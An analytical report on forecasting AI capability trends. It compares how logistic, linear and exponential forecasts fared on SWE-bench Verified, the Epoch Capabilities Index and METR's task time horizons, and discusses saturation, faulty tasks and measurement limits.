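For SWE-bench Verified, a ceiling below 80% was already too low by the end of 2025, and the April 2026 score of 93.9% was at least 14 points above it. Leaving aside the score that OpenAI announced for o3 before its release, the best scores were about 64% in April 2025, 75% in August and 80.9% in December. A logistic curve with a free ceiling can pass exactly through these three points, but it levels off at 86%, which is also below the April 2026 score. The table compares the curve's forecast for April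 2026 with three other forecasts based on the same scores.

| Forecast from the three scores of 2025 | April 2026 | Error against 93.9% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 81% | 13 points too low |
| Logistic, free ceiling | 84% | 10 points too low |
| Logistic, ceiling fixed at 100% | 87% | 7 points too low |
| Straight line in percentage points | 90% | 4 points too low |

All four forecasts were too low, and those with more slowing built in did worse. The straight line came closest even though the scores were well above 50%, where a line should tend to overshoot. It could not have stayed accurate for long, because it would have passed 100% by the autumn. This is also only one test, four months ahead, and memory of published solutions may have inflated the score of 93.9%. Still, progress had slowed over the eight months before December 2025, and a forecaster who was sure then that it would keep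 slowing would have been wrong about the next four months.

The fitted ceiling of 86% would have looked well supported at the time. OpenAI's audit implied a practical ceiling of about 84%. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. Three quite different methods had put the ceiling in the mid-80s, but the next record was at least seven points above the highest of these estimates.

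The three figures measured different things. The fit measured how far progress had slowed, and the audit counted faulty tasks, some of which a model can still solve. The share of problems that any model has solved is a lower bound on the ceiling, because new models can only raise it.

The forum analyst also suggested that this kind of data would be better used to test whether progress has slowed. If the logarithm of the task length that models can handle rises steadily, and the logarithms of the task lengths in a benchmark follow a bell curve, then the score should follow a cumulative bell curve, which is S-shaped and symmetrical. A forecaster could fit the first half of the rise and check whether the second half takes longer, which may mean that progress has really slowed. The signal from one benchmark would be weak, so the analyst proposed combining several.

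### How faulty tasks hide progress

Faulty tasks make this harder because they can flatten the upper half of the curve even while models improve steadily. Suppose a share f of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution. A model that solves a share q of the sound tasks then scores (1 − f)·q, so the practical ceiling is 1 − f.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the most common fault was tests that accept only one particular solution. These affected 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). Another 18.8% had tests for features that the task description doesn't mention.

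The score rose slowly from 74.9% in August 2025 to 80.9% in February 2026. If f is 16%, as the audit implies, dividing by 0.84 converts these scores to 89% and 96% of the sound tasks. In log-odds, that is a gain of 1.15, more than three times the gain of 0.35 in the raw scores. The same two scores are therefore compatible with slow or rapid progress, depending on how many tasks are broken.

The exact share of faulty tasks is unknown. Epoch AI cites separate analyses that put it between 5 and 10%, and doubts that faulty tasks explain why scores stopped near 80%. The later score of 93.9% fits this lower range better, unless much of that score came from memorized answers.

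Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks, suggest that models were improving faster than SWE-bench Verified indicated. Whale Alert reports that models with about 70% on Verified scored only about 23% on Pro. According to OpenAI, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a period that partly overlapped with the slow stretch on Verified. OpenAI has since audited Pro for faulty tasks too, so Pro's scores may run into the same problem.

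### How often benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues found 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks highly saturated. Their saturation index is based on the gap between the best score and the fifth-best. They divide this gap by its standard error to get R, and the index is e^(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as R grows. They count a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

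Their standard error is deliberately large. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of tasks, so a test with 500 tasks is treated as if it had about 22. With scores around 80%, such a test counts as highly saturated if the top five models are within about 7 points of each other. The limit would be about 1.5 points if they used the real number of tasks.

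Akhtar and colleagues divide the index into five classes, from very low to very high. When they replaced the square root of the number of tasks with the number itself, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although their ranking hardly changed. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for the headline figure of how many are saturated.

The index also gives the same result for scores near 20% as for scores near 80%, because the standard error is the same at both. The paper uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. The top model reaches that score by definition, so the index doesn't distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones. A forecaster who mistook a flat score of 20% for the ceiling would undershoot if a new method then raised scores.

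Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend across age groups was not statistically significant. So a two-year forecast for a new benchmark will often extend into the flat part of the curve.

Some common precautions didn't seem to help:

- Private test questions made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, which is too few to rule out a benefit.
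- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice.
- Benchmarks in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because having more tasks reduces the standard error, which lowers the index by definition, but also because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing the questions regularly. That would keep a benchmark useful for comparing models but make its scores harder to forecast, since each refresh can change the maximum achievable score and make new scores incomparable with old ones.

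When scores on a benchmark approach 100%, its makers usually replace it with a harder one, on which scores start near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) introduces a set of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, scored 3% on this set. A later model can gain at most 2.4 percentage points on Tier 4, however capable it is, but about 97 on the new set, where a straight-line forecast in percentage points is again likely to undershoot.

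## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a straight line on a scale built from S-curves

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to show a long trend. To cover a wider range, Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale with no fixed top. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Progress on this scale has been close to a straight line, though the line became steeper in 2024.

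### From percentages to capability

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a larger slope, scores rise from very low to very high over a narrower range of capability.

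Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method needs models scored on several of the same benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume a straight trend over time.

Here is a small invented example with three models and two benchmarks.

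| | Capability | Old benchmark (D = 0, α = 1) | New benchmark (D = 4, α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 73.1% | 1.1% |
| Second model | 3 | 95.3% | 18.2% |
| Third model | 5 | 99.3% | 81.8% |

In practice only the percentages are known, and the capabilities, difficulties and slopes have to be calculated from them. One benchmark has to serve as the anchor, with its difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1. If the old benchmark is the anchor, a model's capability equals its log-odds on that benchmark, which is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. On the new benchmark, the same two models have log-odds of −4.5 and −1.5. The log-odds rise by 3 over two units of capability, so the slope is 1.5, and they reach zero at a capability of 4, which is the new benchmark's difficulty. The third model's 81.8% on the new benchmark corresponds to log-odds of 1.5. Dividing by the slope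 puts the model one unit above the difficulty, so its capability is 5, and no score on the old benchmark is needed to calculate it.

The old test would also measure the third model's capability less precisely. With 500 tasks, the range within one standard error would be 4.6 to 5.8, compared with 4.9 to 5.1 on a new benchmark of the same size.

Suppose the models came out a year apart. A straight line in percentage points through the first two predicts 117% for the third on the old benchmark, which is impossible, and 35% on the new one, which is far too low. A straight line in capability correctly predicts 5, but only because the example assumes steady progress. Real progress can still slow on this scale, but it doesn't have to slow just because models have solved nearly all of a test's tasks.

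### Does the curve have to be a sigmoid?

Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, in which the score is α(C − D), cut off at 0 and 100%. The two versions came out almost level:

| Measure | Sigmoid | Clipped line | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.8641 | 0.8683 | Clipped line |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 | Clipped line |
| AIC | −6,490 | −6,472 | Sigmoid |
| BIC | −5,178 | −5,159 | Sigmoid |

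It is odd that the measures disagree. Both versions have 253 parameters, so their AIC and BIC penalties are equal and only the errors affect the comparison. If all four measures used the same errors, they would have to rank the two versions the same way.

This is probably because they use different errors. The results include a ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the curve to nine tenths of the scores, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every score has been tested. For 1,324 scores and 253 parameters, an AIC of −6,490 implies a mean squared error of about 0.0051, roughly half the 0.0098 in the table. So AIC and BIC, which slightly favor the sigmoid, seem to describe the fit to all the data. The other two measures, which slightly favor the clipped line, seem to describe predictions of scores left out of the fit.

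Neither lead is strong evidence. On unseen scores, the typical miss is 9.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 9.7 for the clipped line. The AIC gap of 18 comes from a difference of only 1.4% in squared errors. AIC magnifies that difference by treating the 1,324 scores as independent, although many come from the same models. The usual weighting rule, which would give the clipped line a weight of about 0.01%, therefore overstates the evidence against it.

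Even a clear winner would not have settled the argument about forecasts, because neither curve involves time. Both curves also flatten at 100%, so the clipped line's slight lead is not evidence against saturation. The choice of curve does affect the spacing of the scale. With the clipped line, the step from 90% to 99% is less than a quarter the size of the step from 50% to 90%, while in the sigmoid's log-odds the two steps are about equal.

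### How a single line has fared

Ho and colleagues found that record-setting models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended the line to October 2028, adding three more gains of that size. They also tested a line drawn at the start of September 2024, a deliberately bad moment to pick, just before the first reasoning models. That line slightly underpredicted the following year's scores.

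The published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points. Three analyses have tested for a change of pace: the paper itself, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Epoch AI's update with data from September 2026.

| Analysis | Break | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year |
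| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | First reasoning models, September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

All three put the later rate at roughly twice the earlier one or a little more, but they share most of their data. The paper's method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

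The second analysis is more careful, though it rests on only 17 record-setting models. Two joined lines scored better than a single line on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines scored better in about 90% of samples on AIC and 80% on BIC. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. So progress probably did speed up, but the range of dates is far too wide to place the change on 8 April.

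A line fitted before the break would have undershot. The table below compares forecasts with the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June 2026. All the forecasts use the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, which are slightly better data than a forecaster would have had at the time.

| Forecast for June 2026 | Index | Error |
|---|---|---|
| *Made in September 2024* | | |
| No change | 130 | 32 points too low |
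| Line through the five records since GPT-4 | 133 | 29 points too low |
| Same line, with LLaMA-65B added at the start | 148 | 14 points too low |
| *Made in December 2025* | | |
| No change | 155 | 7 points too low |
| Line through the nine records by reasoning models | 161 | 2 points too low |

LLaMA-65B came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 16 points lower, so including it makes the line much steeper. A forecaster in 2024 could have defended either starting point, and both forecasts were far too low. The forecast from December 2025 did well, but it covered only six months.

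An acceleration can be described by two straight lines or by a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested eight curves, mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of task length and a mathematics index, though several smoothly accelerating curves came close. A single line did best on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

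None of the eight was a saturating curve, and Epoch AI constrained the smooth ones to bend only upwards. The backtest therefore compares steady progress with faster progress, and not directly with an S-curve, although a slowdown would have shown up as a flatter second line.

By 1 September 2026, no model had beaten Fable 5's June score, and the record was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's line, so a plateau might have seemed plausible. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), matching the line's value for mid-to-late September. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

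Differences of a point or two mean little here, because the scores change over time. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by late October its score was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### A second break at Anthropic?

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main figures are public, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

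Much of this depends on Anthropic's own version of the index. On that version, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. If the estimate of 1.9 is right, a line fitted to Anthropic's models up to October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the gain since then, so this would be another undershoot.

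Yet Epoch AI's line for the whole industry shows no second bend through October 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that the 2024 break was really OpenAI's and that Anthropic had its own in late 2025. On this account, each company's rate doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The public scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

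The size of the change is also uncertain. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the ratio is only 1.3. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) similarly finds that a one-off jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one fits METR's graph quite well. The difference between a jump and a faster rate matters for forecasting because only the faster rate keeps adding to the gain.

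### A scale without a natural unit

A straight trend stays straight if the zero moves or the unit changes size, just as steady warming stays steady when converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The serious objection is that the spacing between index scores depends on the choice of formula. If every capability C is replaced with e^C and the formula is adjusted to match, every predicted benchmark score stays the same. The fit is equally good, but the straight trend becomes exponential. The benchmark scores therefore largely determine which model is ahead, but not how far ahead it is. Claims that progress is linear or that its rate doubled are partly claims about the formula.

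The mix of benchmarks adds to the problem. Many of those introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By one critic's calculation, the newer benchmarks' slopes average about 1.5 times those of older ones. The method allows for different slopes but assumes all benchmarks follow the same S-shape. If they don't, some of the 2024 break could come from the way the method joins old and new benchmarks.

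Ho and colleagues partly addressed this by dropping benchmarks at random and refitting, 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. But every fit used the same sigmoid, so the results can't confirm that its spacing is right.

The best reply is that a forecaster doesn't need a natural unit, because later scores can show on which scale a straight line forecasts better. Ho and colleagues give an exponential formula for converting capability into task length. Converting the same nine reasoning records up to December 2025 with this formula, fitting a straight line in hours and converting the result back gives a forecast of 155 for June 2026, which is 7 points too low and no better than assuming no change. The straight line fitted to the index itself missed by 2 points. This is a single test over six months,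 but it gives a reason to prefer the index's spacing for forecasting, whether or not its points measure equal amounts of intelligence.

The reply works only for forecasts of benchmark results. Even there, a single score hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the current rate. The index is further still from measuring useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

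## METR's time horizons: an exponential trend on a scale with no fixed top

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what a gain of ten points means. METR instead measures AI models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. It can grow from minutes to hours to weeks because the scale has no fixed top. The trend in time horizons is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and forecasters who extended that line have mostly undershot so far.

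### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which comes down to five steps.

1. Time people on every task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Where nobody has produced a usable time, an expert usually estimates one.
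2. Run an AI model on every task several times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a logistic curve to that model's results: p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off h, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.
5. Plot the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates and fit a straight line.

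If h is one hour and β is 1, the model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

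The method uses two curves that are easy to confuse. The logistic curve in step 3 describes one model, with task length on the horizontal axis. It doesn't use release dates, so its S-shape is no evidence about whether AI progress will slow. METR fits the trend across models only in step 5, using an exponential. In its March 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects a logistic trend, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling.

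The horizon can keep doubling while the share of tasks solved at any fixed length follows an ordinary S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Suppose β stays at 1 and horizons double every four months. A model with a one-hour horizon solves 20% of four-hour tasks. Eight months later the best model solves 50% of them, and eight months after that it solves 80%.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason why the horizon might grow exponentially. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and the model fails each with probability ε. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises success on a single step only from 99% to 99.9%, but it lengthens the horizon from about 69 steps to about 690. If the error rate falls exponentially, the horizon rises exponentially.

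If a model had the same independent chance of failing at each step, its horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was only about a tenth (calculated from METR's figures). Some tasks are evidently much harder for the model than others of the same length, so a single error rate per step can't describe them all.

### The doubling times and the forecasts

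In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, METR's report also suggested that it might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, though this was based on only six data points.

METR's January 2026 revision supported the faster rate. METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over the whole period it was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks.

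Some of the change came from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models haven't changed.

In November 2026 METR published another update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months) and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The forum post had expected the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 to slow in 2026 or 2027. The new doubling time is longer than the earlier 89 days, but the tasks have changed again, so we can't conclude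 from this comparison that progress has slowed.

The next table compares forecasts calculated for this report with the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The March 2025 forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes, and the January 2026 forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. The straight lines in hours run through the starting model and an earlier one, which is GPT-4 for the March 2025 forecast and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the January 2026 forecast.

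| Forecast | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Made in March 2025* | | |
| No change | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Straight line in hours | 1.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 2.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| *Made in January 2026* | | |
| No change | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Straight line in hours | 6.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 6.8 hours | 14 hours |
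| Doubling every 131 days | 7.8 hours | 25 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.4 hours | 53 hours |
| *Reported horizon* | *12 hours* | *About 40 hours* |

The original trend's forecasts were too low by a factor of four in February and almost seven in September. The trend would have reached the measured 12 hours in April 2027 and 40 hours in April 2028, 14 and 19 months after the actual results. Using a doubling time of 196 days raises the two forecasts to only 3.2 and 7 hours. Only the steepest line in the table overshot, by about five weeks of growth at the rate it predicted.

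Both reported horizons are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show which of the January forecasts was better. The interval does rule out the 2.9 hours predicted by the original trend. The September figure comes from a news report and a different set of tasks, and 40 hours is simply the usual length of a working week. Still, even a straight line in hours fitted in January 2026 was too low by a factor of four.

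### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains why that forecast already looked too low in March.

She started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend was slightly less than two doublings a year, which gives a little under 20 hours. It wasn't clear whether the recent pace was faster than that trend, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Todd made much the same compromise in his forecasts of percentage scores, with the same result.

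Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 was released with a horizon of about 12 hours. More than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the year had happened by early February. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but other evidence also suggested that progress was faster than she had expected. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also completed a few very well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

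Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September, her January median was clearly too low, and the horizon had reached her 80th percentile with more than three months left in the year. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would be just below 80 hours at the end of the year. Her revised guess may therefore turn out somewhat too high, though by less than half a doubling.

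Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the last, but they can split a month-long software project and nearly always split one that takes years. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep going on projects of any size, and the horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. She thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. METR tries to exclude the simplest cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks.

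### Where the measurements run out

Although the time horizon has no fixed maximum, the lengths of METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure reliably. None of the 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that much longer tasks were needed. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

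To find the 50% crossing, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 tasks that take 16 hours, and its success falls with task length about as slowly as Opus 4.6's did (β = 0.6). The formula then gives a horizon of 31 hours. With 14 successes, it gives 66 hours. Two more successes roughly double the estimate, and no tasks longer than 16 hours exist to check which estimate is right.

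Short tasks can move the estimate too. In a March 2026 note, Alexander Barry of METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so if the model fails a few of them, the fit makes the whole curve shallower and moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks.

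A forecaster could easily mistake these effects for changes in AI progress. A sudden leap might come from luck on two tasks. If a model solved every task in the set, the next, better model would score no higher. Neither result would be evidence about whether AI itself has a ceiling.

The November update pushed this limit back. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make the claim in their title and add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

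Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings don't contradict the exponential trend, which concerns tasks with checkable answers, but they make it harder to treat the trend as a measure of general AI ability.

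### Does the scale distort the trend?

Barry's note tests how much the horizons depend on METR's statistical choices. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would reduce them by up to 35%. The human times are also noisy. 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

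Noise of this kind tends to inflate the top of the scale, because the longest recorded task times are likely to be overestimates. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise, measured how much the horizons rose and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 25–40% shorter than the published one, while the horizons of earlier models hardly changed. He stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

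A correction that affects only the newest models makes the trend less steep. The horizon doubled every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about one hour, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 40% lower, the horizon doubled every 122 days, still much faster than the seven months in the original forecast. Barry thinks the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these choices. For instance, leaving out the public tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did so well on five public machine-learning problems.

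Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the spacing of the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a spline, a flexible curve that lets difficulty rise with task length at any speed, to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks.

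The curve rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the spline wasn't just following noise by predicting results on families of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their central estimates beat the standard formula on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves are almost the same.

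By early 2025, the leading models had horizons of about an hour, so the flat stretch can't explain their later doublings, which all lie beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the trend also looks straight on a scale of ability, much as it does on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

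The finding matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks that take weeks or months. Horizons will jump without much progress in ability if the curve has another flat stretch there, and stall while models keep improving if it has a steep one. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of past horizons means assuming that neither will happen.

In a third check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Most of Barry's corrections lower them, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

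The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling every task's length would double every horizon and leave the slope of the logarithms unchanged. Only a percentage error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, and METR's public data can't rule this out. They would finish sooner, making the long tasks look shorter than they are, so the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

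### Benchmark hours and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. He compares benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside the two companies. All of his horizons are for an 80% success rate.

When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. He also estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These numbers depend on his reading of the companies' data.

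The 26.7 hours isn't a METR measurement. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, and the result seems too long even for METR's own tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is about a tenth of that, as it was for Opus 4.6, then the 80% horizon in September was around four hours. The ratio of 133 would then split into two parts:

- The converted horizon is nearly seven times what METR's tasks suggest. This is an overshoot of the benchmark.
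- METR's tasks suggest a horizon about 20 times as long as the one for real work at OpenAI. This is an overshoot only for someone who takes benchmark hours to be working hours.

The split is rough, because Barry found that other curves can double a model's 80% horizon, which would change the two factors to about 3 and 40. Either way, most of the gap lies between METR's tasks and real work. Naam's ratios for the same models, 33 and 41, are a better guide to its size than 133 and 177.

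METR has long warned against reading its horizons as working hours. Its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. People who attempt them start without background, like new hires, so an employee who knows the code would often need much less time. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Hong's results on Epoch AI's own work fit this pattern.

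The 80% threshold may exaggerate the gap. One objection Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose that 15% of them are, for example because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then solve 94% of the possible ones. For a model like Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6, this would shorten the 80% horizon from 71 minutes to seven with no change in the model's ability (own calculation).

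Naam's other claim, that the gap is widening, matters more for forecasts. He finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A constant gap would not change the doubling time. Real work would just lag the benchmark by a fixed number of doublings, and a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. METR found such a pattern when it compared different fields, which had similar exponential trends at very different levels.

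A fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain a widening gap, because it shortens every horizon by the same factor as long as β stays the same. But staff may give harder and vaguer work to better models, which would hold the measured horizon down while the models improve. Four months of data from one company are too little to distinguish this effect from slower progress on real work.

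## The 2026 claim that AI progress had passed its inflection point

On 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate, progress had begun to slow eight months before the paper appeared. On 20 February, METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 that was several times the curve's ceiling.

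### A single S-curve

Ge and colleagues criticized METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which extended an exponential to predict that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR discussed the S-curve only in an appendix and, according to Ge and colleagues, dismissed it because the fitted inflection point was far in the future.

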